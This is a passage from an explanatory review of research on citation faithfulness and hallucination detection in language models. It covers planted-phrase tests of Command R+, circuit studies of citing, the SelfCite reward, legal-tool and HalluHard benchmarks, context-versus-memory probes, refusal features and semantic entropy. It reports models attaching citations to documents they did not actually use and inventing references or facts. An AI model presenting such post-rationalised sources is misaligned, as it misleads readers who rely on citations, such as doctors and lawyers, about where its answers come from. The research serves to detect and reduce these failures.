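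## Citations: supporting documents the model may not have used

ContextCite reruns a model many times to find out which sentences in the prompt an answer depends on. Many products instead ask the model to name its sources. In retrieval-augmented generation, where the prompt includes passages from a search, the model often adds numbered citations so that readers can check each claim against the passage it supposedly came from.

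### Four ways a citation can fail

Suppose a doctor asks an assistant for a drug's maximum daily dose, and it replies "60 mg [1]". The table gives four hypothetical examples of what [1] could be.

| Problem | What [1] turns out to be | How a reader could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Missing work | An article that doesn't exist | Search for the title |
| Unsupported claim | A real guideline that gives 40 mg | Read the guideline |
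| False source | A web page that gives 60 mg, although the true maximum is 40 mg | Compare it with other sources |
| Unused source | A guideline that correctly gives 60 mg, although the model took the figure from memory | Not possible from the text alone |

A citation is correct if the cited document supports the claim. A citation fails this test if the work doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim, but passes if the answer repeats the source's false claim. A citation also passes if the answer is true and the document supports it but the model didn't use the document. Such a citation lacks faithfulness, which Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define as whether a citation reflects how the model actually produced its answer.

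A doctor who reads every cited guideline loses little if the assistant didn't use one of them, since the guideline still confirms the dose. But people who don't read them may assume from the citations that the assistant works from its documents. If it works from memory, it could keep writing "60 mg [1]" after a new edition of the guideline lowers the maximum to 40 mg. Wallat and colleagues worry most about law and medicine, where the documents are complex and a mismatch is hard to spot.

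### What makes a citation faithful

Under Wallat and colleagues' definition, a citation that links a statement to a document is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The document is one of those the system retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

Automatic evaluations usually test only whether the cited document supports the statement, using an entailment model or a similar judge. The researchers derive two testable consequences from the causal condition. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or get it from another document or its memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should too.

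Altering the document is the more direct test, but it can be inconclusive. If the answer stays the same, the model may never have used the document, or it may have used the original version and then relied on what it learned in training once the document changed.

Some systems write the whole answer first and then run a separate search for documents that support it. Their citations cannot be faithful, because the cited documents played no part in the writing. A model asked to cite as it writes can produce faithful citations, but it might still answer from memory and then look for a retrieved document that agrees, perhaps just by matching words. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.

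In their example, a model must name the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that Berlin is the capital, and another that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that recalls "Berlin" from memory and then searches the documents for that word could cite either one. A reader can see the mistake if the model cites the nightlife document, but a citation to the other document looks the same as a faithful one.

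### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically to answer from retrieved documents. They gave the model questions from Natural Questions, each with the search system's five top-ranked Wikipedia passages. Cohere's prompt has the model predict which passages are relevant and which it should cite, write the answer without citations, then rewrite it with them.

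The experiment had four steps:

1. Let the model answer a question with citations.
2. Take a cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".
3. Append the phrase to the end of a different document, with no explanation around it.
4. Ask the question again with the altered document in the prompt, and check whether the model now cites it for that phrase.

The new answer repeated the original phrase in 63% to 70% of cases, and the percentages below refer only to those.

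| Document that received the phrase | Questions | Model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

A bare phrase at the end of a passage supports no claim, so these citations suggest that the model matches words. It rarely cited a random document, so it seems to need a passage on the right topic as well.

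According to the paper's abstract, up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is the share of trials in which a planted phrase misled the model, in the condition where this happened most often. It is not a rate for ordinary use, and how many of Command R+'s ordinary citations are post-rationalised remains unknown.

The experiment also doesn't show where the answers came from. The passage the model had originally cited was normally still in the prompt, so the model could have taken the answer from there and then added a careless extra citation. Because the planted phrase doesn't support the claim, these citations are incorrect as well as unfaithful, like a citation to the nightlife document. The test cannot detect the harder case, a correct citation to a document the model didn't use.

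Some of the 57% may be more justified than they appear, because a relevant passage might already have described the right penguin without naming it, and the added name would then complete the evidence. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model and that their test assumes the inserted text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. They call for work on models' internal states to check this assumption.

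### Which components decide to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, published in June, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that determine whether it adds a citation. They used activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two slightly different prompts, copy some of its internal values from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. If copying one component's values is enough to change the output, that component has a causal influence on it.

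Both prompts asked a simple question, such as the capital of Uganda. One contained a document with the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda"), and the other contained a sentence of the same form about something else. The instructions were to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation. After "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the model should therefore continue with an opening bracket in the first prompt and with a full stop in the second. The researchers measured its preference by subtracting the logit (the raw score) of the full stop from that of the bracket:

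score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Here "relevant" and "irrelevant" are the differences in the two unaltered runs, and "patched" is the difference after copying. If the relevant document gives +4, the irrelevant one −2, and the patched run +1, the score is 3/6, so the copied values restored half the preference for citing.

Citation depends on many components of the model. An early layer modifies the representation of "Uganda" in the document, and the model passes this change on to the word "Uganda" in the question. Although the question is identical in both prompts, copying the internal values at that word from one prompt to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. Layers 10 to 20 then add many smaller contributions. Corrupting one attention head there (a component that moves information between positions in the text) removed more than 60% of the preference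 for citing, but restoring a single head typically brought back only 10% to 30%. This suggests that several conditions must hold at once before the model cites.

van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on a shallow shortcut, checking whether the document and the question name the same thing. They also found that the internal values at the answer itself ("Kampala") were not among the strongest influences, as they would expect if the citation followed from using the document to find the answer.

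The shortcut is plausible and would explain why Command R+ was misled by planted phrases. But in these prompts only the relevant document names the country in the question, so a model would behave the same way whether it recognised the matching name or the answer. A document about Uganda that omits its capital would help distinguish the two. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they couldn't test whether it used the same components for the answer and the citation.

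Strengthening or weakening the components they had found changed the model's behaviour. Multiplying the outputs of those that favour citing by 1.2 recovered more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening components to 60% removed nine of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. On 6,808 harder questions that require several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right ones rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. The share stayed low partly because the scoring missed citations in other formats, such as "from Document 1". The intervention makes the model cite more readily whether or not it used the document, so the added citations are not necessarily faithful.

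### Rewarding citations that matter

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, train a model to cite the sentences its statements depend on. Their method measures how probable the model finds its own statement after two changes to the context, one that removes the cited sentences and one that removes everything else. A good citation should be necessary, so that the statement becomes much less probable without it, and sufficient, so that the statement stays probable when nothing else is left:

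necessity = log p(statement | full context) − log p(statement | context without the cited sentences)

sufficiency = log p(statement | cited sentences only) − log p(statement | full context)

The reward is the sum of the two. The full-context terms cancel, which leaves

reward = log p(statement | cited sentences only) − log p(statement | context without the cited sentences)

The table applies this to the statement "15 mg" from the clinic note, with invented probabilities.

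| Situation | Probability with cited sentences only | Probability without cited sentences | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence states the dose, and the model cites it | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2.64 |
| Two sentences state the dose, and the model cites one | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Two sentences state the dose, and the model cites both | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 |
| The model knows the usual dose, and cites the sentence that states it | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.11 |

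Repeated facts cause less trouble here than for leave-one-out scores, because the reward applies to the whole set of cited sentences and is higher when both copies are cited. But when the model can already give the dose without the document, every possible citation gets about the same small reward, so the reward gives little basis for choosing one.

The formula would also usually give a high reward for citing the entire context, since removing the cited text would leave nothing. Chuang and colleagues therefore exclude candidates that cite more than 384 tokens, unless the cited text is a single sentence.

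The researchers started from LongCite-8B, a Llama model that others had trained to cite individual sentences. The simplest use of the reward is to sample ten possible citations for each statement and keep the one with the highest reward. They also used the improved citations to train the model on 2,000 questions about documents, teaching it to prefer its answer with the new citations over the same answer with the old ones. The benchmark, LongBench-Cite, uses GPT-4o to judge whether the cited sentences support each statement and whether each cited sentence is needed as support, and combines the results into an F1 score.

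| Method | Citation F1 | Average citation length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted to cite | 65.6 | 220 |
| ContextCite with 256 trials | 68.9 | 101 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 84 |
| LongCite-8B, best of ten citations | 77.5 | 93 |
| LongCite-8B after preference training | 77.9 | 106 |
| LongCite-8B, both | 79.1 | 95 |

Longer citations alone do not explain the gain. On one of the five datasets, choosing the longest of the ten candidates raised F1 by only one point, while choosing by the reward raised it by 4.7. But when the researchers didn't add random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training pairs, the model learned to cite more text, and its F1 on that dataset fell from 71.5 to 60.5, below its score before training.

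Chuang and colleagues optimise citations to pick out the sentences a statement depends on, but the benchmark measures whether the cited sentences support the statement. The higher F1 shows that the sentences a statement depends on also tend to support it. It doesn't show how many citations are faithful in the causal sense, although that number has probably improved because the reward is based on removing text. The method also leaves the answers nearly unchanged, with an average correctness of 69.6 before the preference training and 69.8 after it. If an answer came from the model's memory, better citations won't make it depend on the document.

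### Legal research tools in 2024

Lawyers were among the first professionals to buy retrieval systems with citations, and some vendors advertised their systems as free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?* (circulated in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025). They put more than 200 legal questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4 without retrieval, and graded the answers by hand.

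They rated each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and its key claims as grounded (cited to a source that supports them), misgrounded (cited to a source that doesn't) or ungrounded (not cited). An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. This included a true statement of the law cited to a case that doesn't support it, because a lawyer who relies on the citation could be in as much trouble as one who relies on a false statement.

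Retrieval reduced hallucination in legal research tools but did not eliminate it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about 17% of their answers and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%, compared with about 43% for GPT-4. Although Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates, Lexis+ AI gave an accurate and grounded answer about 65% of the time, while Ask Practical Law AI did so only about a fifth of the time and left most of the other questions without a complete answer.

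These products have changed since, so the rates are out of date. The categories are still useful, but they only show whether the cited document supports the answer. An answer classed as grounded could have come from what GPT-4 learned about a famous case in training, with the tool's database supplying only the citation.

### HalluHard: checking citations over three turns

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) presents a benchmark that reuses many of the Stanford study's legal questions. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. After the tested model answers, another language model reads the conversation and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time. Each question outside programming comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations.

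A judge based on GPT-5-mini extracts individual claims and their citations from an answer, searches the web for the cited works and reads the relevant parts, including PDFs. It then checks whether each reference exists and is accurate, and whether the source supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. In the paper's example, a model cites a real paper on the SimpleQA benchmark for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim passes the first check but fails the second, because the SimpleQA paper requires answers that don't change over time.

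Two annotators also checked about 120 claims about research papers. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content. The judge matched their agreed verdicts on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content, so its verdicts on content are somewhat less reliable than a person's.

The table gives the percentage of hallucinated claims for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search. For programming, it instead gives the percentage of responses that contain an invented package, import or function, so the average mixes two kinds of measurement.

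| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Neither model is among the newest any more, but Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average hallucination rate of all 17 configurations in the paper. A model without search has to recall its sources from memory, and a true claim with a misremembered paper attached counts as a hallucination, so the rates without search don't measure how often the models' claims are false. GPT-5.2's rate for law and Opus 4.5's rate for programming were slightly higher with search.

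For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. The last column below is all hallucinated claims minus the reference failures, which leaves the claims that cite a real work but misstate its content.

| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Real reference, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
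| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of the missing references for both models. The share of claims that misstate a real work fell by half for Opus 4.5 but barely changed for GPT-5.2, so nearly all of GPT-5.2's improvement came from having fewer missing references. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so the models often cited papers they had not read in full. Claude cited encyclopedic web pages much more often than GPT, which retrieved more research papers. Claude's lower rate may therefore come partly from choosing sources that are easier to read, not from reading them more carefully.

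Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later in the conversation. Hallucination rates tended to rise with each turn on the questions that required citations, but tended to fall in programming, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower. Once a model has written a false reference, that reference is part of its context. A later answer that repeats it depends on the context and agrees with it, so a method that measures only dependence on the context would not detect the error.

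Fan and colleagues treat a real source with a verifiable passage as evidence that the model is drawing on that document. Wallat and colleagues dispute that inference, since a model can also recall a fact from elsewhere and attach a paper that happens to contain it. HalluHard can catch missing works and unsupported claims, but it would need to remove or alter the models' sources to find those they cited without using.

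## Signals inside the model: telling passage from memory

When a model correctly cites a document it didn't use, the text doesn't show that the document went unused. The model's internal values might, because reading a name in a passage and recalling it from training could involve different computations. If a model's weights are public, researchers can record these values, known as activations, and train a small classifier, called a probe, on them. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability, here the probability that an answer came from memory.

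Ben-Levi and colleagues used probes to look for cases where a model ignored an image. Probing leaves the model's computation unchanged, unlike the activation patching that van Dort and Heuss applied to citations. An accurate probe therefore shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it.

### Labels without a contradiction

To train a probe for the source of an answer, researchers need answers whose source they already know. Earlier studies gave models passages that contradicted their memory and labelled each answer by the side it agreed with. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that such labels mix up where an answer came from with how a model settles a conflict. Their own dataset, AttriWiki, leaves the model only one source at a time:

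1. Take a passage from Wikipedia and choose up to three names in it.
2. Test whether the model can produce each name from memory, using three kinds of prompt. One success is enough for the name to count as known.
3. If the model knows the name, delete every mention of it from the passage. If it doesn't, leave the name in and delete a different one, so that both kinds of passage have a gap.
4. Add an unfinished sentence that calls for the name, and let the model complete it.
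5. Record the activations, with the label "memory" for deleted names and "context" for visible ones.

This produced roughly 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The main probe combines the activations from all layers at the first token of the answer. On unseen articles, it reached F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.92, averaged over the two labels. Using the last token of the name instead raised the scores to between 0.94 and 0.96.

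A classifier given only the passages' text scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording alone partly reveals the answer. Passages with known names use more general words, such as "countries" and "nationalities".

The probe also labelled 92% to almost 100% of answers correctly on SQuAD, where the questions come with passages, and 96% to almost 100% on WebQuestions, where they don't. But the correct label in this test was "context" for every SQuAD answer and "memory" for every WebQuestions answer, so a probe that only detected whether there was a passage would do just as well.

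### What the controls rule out

In AttriWiki, the model can answer from memory exactly when the passage lacks the answer. Brink and colleagues separated these two conditions by using SQuAD questions that the models could already answer without a passage.

| Passage given with a known fact | Result |
|---|---|
| An unrelated passage | The probe attributed 92% of answers to memory |
| An unrelated passage that contains the answer's exact words | The probe was right 72.4% of the time, with memory as the expected source |
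| The original passage, which states the answer | The probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context |

The 92% shows that the probe doesn't just detect whether a passage is present, and the 87.1% shows that it doesn't just detect whether the model knows the fact, since the model knew all of these facts.

The planted answers were harder to classify. A more complex probe, which had done slightly better on AttriWiki, fell to 54.1%, barely above guessing. Brink and colleagues conclude that it had learned to look for repeated names, and that the simpler probe is more robust. However, the test is scored on the assumption that the model didn't copy the planted words. It could have, so some of the simpler probe's apparent mistakes may be correct.

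The researchers take the 87.1% as evidence that models prefer the passage when either source could supply the answer. But their only evidence is the probe's output, and the activations might also differ because the passage states the answer, whichever source the model uses. Changing the answer in the passage, as NQ-Swap does, would test this more directly.

The AttriWiki probe, without retraining, scored between 0.77 and 0.81 on contradictory statements, where the model's answer shows whether it followed the passage or its memory. An earlier probe, trained on contradictions, scored between 0.64 and 0.76. On questions about companies and their products, the AttriWiki probe scored only 0.37 to 0.63, probably because its training data contained almost no such facts.

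### Wrong source, wrong answer

Models made more errors when they answered from the wrong source. When the passage was unrelated and the model needed its memory, relying on the passage raised the error rate by up to about 70%. When the model didn't know the fact and needed the passage, relying on memory raised the error rate by about 30%. These are relative increases, so a 70% increase would turn an error rate of 20% into 34%.

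The researchers used the probe to infer which source each answer relied on, but did not change the source themselves. A confusing question could therefore cause both a wrong answer and an unusual probe result. Many answers were also wrong even though they came from the right source, as when a model uses the correct passage but picks the wrong name from it.

A trained probe adds almost no computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. But each model needs its own probe, and the method works less well on answers that don't centre on a name, such as summaries or advice, which may draw on both the passage and the model's memory in the same sentence.

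### Attention as a warning sign

Each attention head in a model brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, using weights that add up to 1. If the heads give a passage little weight while the model answers a question about it, the answer may come from memory.

*The Map of Misbelief* builds a detector on this idea and tests it on two kinds of hallucination, extrinsic and intrinsic. Like Bang and colleagues, the paper measures extrinsic hallucination against the training data. It counts an answer as an intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the context or adds a detail missing from the context, so "after a fall" in the clinic summary would be intrinsic by this definition.

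The detector adapts an existing method called RAUQ, which calculates a confidence for each token of the answer:

confidence = α × p(token) + (1 − α) × attention × confidence in the previous token

α sets the balance between the token's own probability and the confidence carried over from earlier tokens. Suppose α is 0.5, the token's probability is 0.8 and the previous confidence is 0.7. Attention of 0.4 then gives a confidence of 0.54, and attention of 0.1 gives 0.44. The original method uses attention to the preceding token, which tends to drop when a model is making an error. One of the new versions uses the average attention to all the input tokens.

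The researchers compared these detectors with semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. Across six open models, semantic entropy was best at detecting extrinsic hallucinations, while attention to the input was among the best signals for intrinsic ones. On passages that contradict themselves, the detector using input attention ranked a bad answer from Qwen2.5-7B as less certain than a good one 72.2% of the time, compared with 46.9% for semantic entropy, which is slightly worse than guessing. A likely reason is that a model without the facts invents a different answer each time, whereas a misleading passage leads it to the same wrong answer repeatedly.

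It is less clear that attention to the passage explains the success. The original RAUQ, which uses only attention to the previous token, scored 70.9% on the same test. Attention weights add up to 1, so the average attention to 500 input tokens cannot exceed 1/500. Such a small value can hardly change the confidence in a probable token, and matters mainly for very improbable ones. The researchers also chose the α that gave the best results on the benchmarks they then reported, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

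### Why attention doesn't establish a cause

High attention to a passage does not show that the passage caused the answer. An attention weight controls how much a head takes from a token's position, but later layers can cancel the head's output or make no use of it. A model could attend closely to "15 mg" in a clinic note and still write the dose it would have written without the note.

Attention heads often give large weights to the first tokens of a text regardless of their meaning, a pattern known as an attention sink. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found that attention normally falls with distance. Llama-3.2-1B's attention appeared to jump at exactly 100 tokens, to more than three times its level at five tokens, because the sampling had landed on the first token of the text.

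Dangal and Shakya also tested whether changing attention changes behaviour by adding a bias that favoured articles, prepositions and punctuation. This raised attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%. Predictions from GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B did not improve, those from Llama-3.2-3B seemed to get worse, and the effects on OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out. These are small models without instruction tuning, and the researchers confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, whereas the lack of improvement concerns longer distances. The experiment also provides little evidence about tokens that state a fact. Still, it shows that increasing attention to a token does not necessarily increase its influence on the output.

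Attention can predict how much each part of the input influences the output if researchers first calibrate it against the effects of deleting parts of the input. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) start from the observation that attention heads focus on different things. In one of their examples, a model answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football game. One head gives high weights to the three distances that appear in the answer, but two others concentrate on apparently unrelated words, so averaging all the heads obscures the useful one.

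Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each head:

score of a source = sum over heads of (coefficient × attention to that source)

AT2 learns its coefficients from 2,000 training examples. For each example, it deletes random parts of the input 32 times and fits its scores to the resulting changes in the answer's probability. This training takes about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. AT2 performed about as well as a ContextCite-style method that makes many deletions for every answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averages of attention did badly.

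Because AT2 learns from deletions, it has the same limits. A sentence should still score low if the model can produce its content from memory, however much attention the sentence gets.

### A default tendency to decline

A model that has no relevant passage or memory should decline to answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They split the model's activations into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and followed how the features strengthen or suppress one another.

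Researchers asked the model which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to it. One group of features promoted naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed it, and the model produced an apology. The "can't answer" features seem to be active by default, because features that respond to almost any question in a chat activate them. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model produced "Basketball".

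The same mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Its "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because it recognised his name. With the "can't answer" features suppressed, the model produced a plausible guess from his field.

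The researchers tested this account by strengthening or weakening features while the model answered.

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthen the "known answer" features | The model names a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Weaken the "known answer" features | The model sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" |
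| Michael Jordan's sport | Strengthen the "unknown name" features | This alone does not make the model decline |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weaken the "known answer" features substantially | The model eventually declines |

Most of the results fit the account, but the third does not. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. The Karpathy case is a single example, so it doesn't show how many invented answers arise this way.

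### Later tests on other models

The best support from 2026 comes from Brzezinka's *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*. He asked Gemma-4-12B about Polish athletes, of whom 42 were well known, 42 obscure and 42 invented. He computed a "familiarity" direction by subtracting the average activations for the unfamiliar names from those for the well-known ones, then added or subtracted this direction while the model wrote.

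Pushing well-known athletes towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Pushing the obscure and invented ones towards "familiar" lowered refusals from 73% to 0%, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Random changes of the same size produced no refusals and often reduced the output to nonsense. Brzezinka cautions that he calculated the direction from the same athletes he tested it on, and that he applied it throughout the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can control Gemma's refusals, but not that it normally does.

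Recognising a name doesn't always affect a model's behaviour. Probes could also distinguish real names from invented ones in the Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models, but the largest model in each family never refused in 1,600 answers. Gemma's refusals depended on more than familiarity, since it refused 52% to 64% of the time for real people but only 3% for cities.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in the much smaller Gemma 2-2B. A probe separated real from invented entities perfectly from the fifth layer on, but the model still made up answers about most of the invented ones. One feature was active for 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50-fold did not increase refusals. A direction calculated from average activations, much like Brzezinka's, made the model refuse less often.

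The direction that best identified invented entities was almost at right angles to the one that promoted refusal words. Steering the model with a mixture of the two raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones. The steered model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. A comparison on 20 invented entities was too small to show whether the mixture works better than the first direction alone. Llama-3.2-1B had nearly the same angle between its directions but refused every invented name without steering, so the angle doesn't predict what a model will do. Galeone and colleagues used small test sets, mostly of 20 to 55 questions per condition.

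Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe a different sequence from the one in Claude. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions with no known answer and passages that lack the necessary information. Just before the first word of a reply, they measured

margin = logit of the likeliest token that begins an answer − logit of the likeliest token that begins a refusal

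A positive margin favours answering, and its sign matched what the models went on to do in 97.6% of cases. On average, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more.

The components that favoured answering acted mostly in earlier layers, and the later components that favoured declining were often too weak to outweigh them. Moderately strengthening the later group reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised refusals of answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even extreme strengthening did not eliminate the unsupported answers.

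Removing the components that favour answering made the models answer more often, which doesn't fit the simple picture of two opposing groups. The removal switched 31.7% of decisions from declining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. A classifier that used the components' contributions separately was correct 81.4% of the time, compared with about 69% for the margin alone, and cut refusals of answerable questions to 12.7%.

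These findings suggest that declining by default is not universal, though they don't refute the account of Claude, since the models and questions were different. The kind of fact requested may also matter. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tests four models on made-up subjects and 15 kinds of relation between a subject and a fact about it. For some relations, a model can apply roughly the same simple transformation to any subject to get the answer, which can produce a plausible answer even for a subject that doesn't exist. The closer a relation came to this pattern, the more often the models invented an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

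## Questions without a source text: invented answers and learned mistakes

When a user asks a factual question without supplying a document, researchers have no context to remove or alter. They can instead ask the question again to see whether the answer changes, or test whether the model had learned the correct answer.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. The disagreement between the answers shows that the model was guessing, though a reader who saw only one of them could have taken it for a fact.

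Researchers often call such an answer a confabulation, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) defines as an arbitrary and incorrect output. An arbitrary answer can change when the model is asked the same question again.

### How semantic entropy works

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues turned this instability into a detection method called semantic entropy. It has four steps:

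1. Ask the model the same question several times, sampling at random so that the answers can differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning.
3. Calculate p, the share of the answers in each group.
4. Add up −p log p over all the groups.

In the grouping method that *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes, an entailment model compares each new answer with one answer from every existing group. If the two answers entail each other, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one. "Vienna" and "It was Vienna" therefore count as one answer. "Vienna, in 1791" entails "Vienna" but is not entailed by it, so these two would form separate groups even though they agree on the city.

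In an invented example, a model answers ten times when asked where an obscure composer died.

| Answer | Number of samples | p | −p log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| Prague | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Graz | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Linz | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.28 nats |

Ten different cities would give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. Without the grouping, ten differently worded answers that all named Vienna would also give 2.30.

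If a model names the same wrong city in all ten answers, the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be if all ten were correct. Semantic entropy can therefore detect arbitrary inventions but misses mistakes the model makes consistently, such as a popular misconception learned from its training data.

Kalai and colleagues give an example close to this second kind. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it always answered "2" or "3", when the right answer is 1. Because the answers fall into only two groups, their entropy cannot exceed 0.69 nats, about half the figure for the composer, even though every answer was wrong.

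The method can also raise false alarms. A request to name any river in France should produce many different answers, all of them correct.

### Cheaper versions

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as writing one, not counting the work of grouping them. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) therefore trains a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations. The training labels come from how much the samples disagree, so training doesn't require correct answers. On Llama-2-7B, the probes detected hallucinations better than probes trained directly on whether answers were correct, but not as well as methods that use ten times as much computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) keeps the sampling but uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the entropy with less computation.

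*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* objects that the probabilities used to calculate entropy can shift greatly after small changes to the model. It proposes adjusting the confidence level of a detector's hallucination reports to account for uncertainty in the entropy.

### Ignorance, and error despite knowledge

A model can answer a question incorrectly even when its weights hold the correct answer. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate these errors from cases where the weights don't hold the answer. They found that the first kind was common across models and datasets.

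Ignorance and instability are separate properties, so a false answer can fall into any of four classes. The table applies them to the composer.

| Has the model learned where he died? | It names different cities | It keeps naming the same wrong city |
|---|---|---|
| No | A guess, with high entropy | A learned mistake, with zero entropy |
| Yes | The right city competes with others, with high entropy | An error made with certainty, with zero entropy |

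Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. It doesn't measure whether the model ever learned the right answer, which matters for choosing a remedy. A model that never learned the fact needs a document that contains it, or should decline to answer. If the model did learn it, a different prompt or a change to its activations might bring out the right answer. Simhi and colleagues report that telling the two cases apart helps to reduce hallucination. They also found that different models fail on different questions, so they recommend training each model's detector on that model's own mistakes.

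Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) study the bottom right cell in a later paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They show that models can give false answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge, and that this happens consistently across models and datasets. Existing methods for reducing hallucination have trouble with these cases. For example, a system that declines to answer whenever the model is uncertain would still give these false answers.

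Both papers depend on a test of what a model knows, and there is no obvious threshold for counting something as known. AttriWiki, described in the previous section, counts a name as known if even one of three kinds of prompt gets the model to produce it. A researcher who required the right answer every time would move many errors from the bottom row to the top row. Recognising a person's name also doesn't show that a model knows the facts about them, as Claude's invented answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers showed.

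### How the definition changes the results

Semantic entropy is one of many uncertainty estimators, which are scores meant to show how unsure a model is. In May 2026, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* compared 46 of them on four tasks, each with its own definition of a bad response:

- In RAGTruth, the response contains at least one statement that the supplied passage contradicts or doesn't support.
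- In the short questions from HalluLens, the answer is wrong.
- In the long answers from HalluLens, too few claims have support in Wikipedia.
- In the HalluLens questions about nonexistent things, the model fails to reject the false premise.
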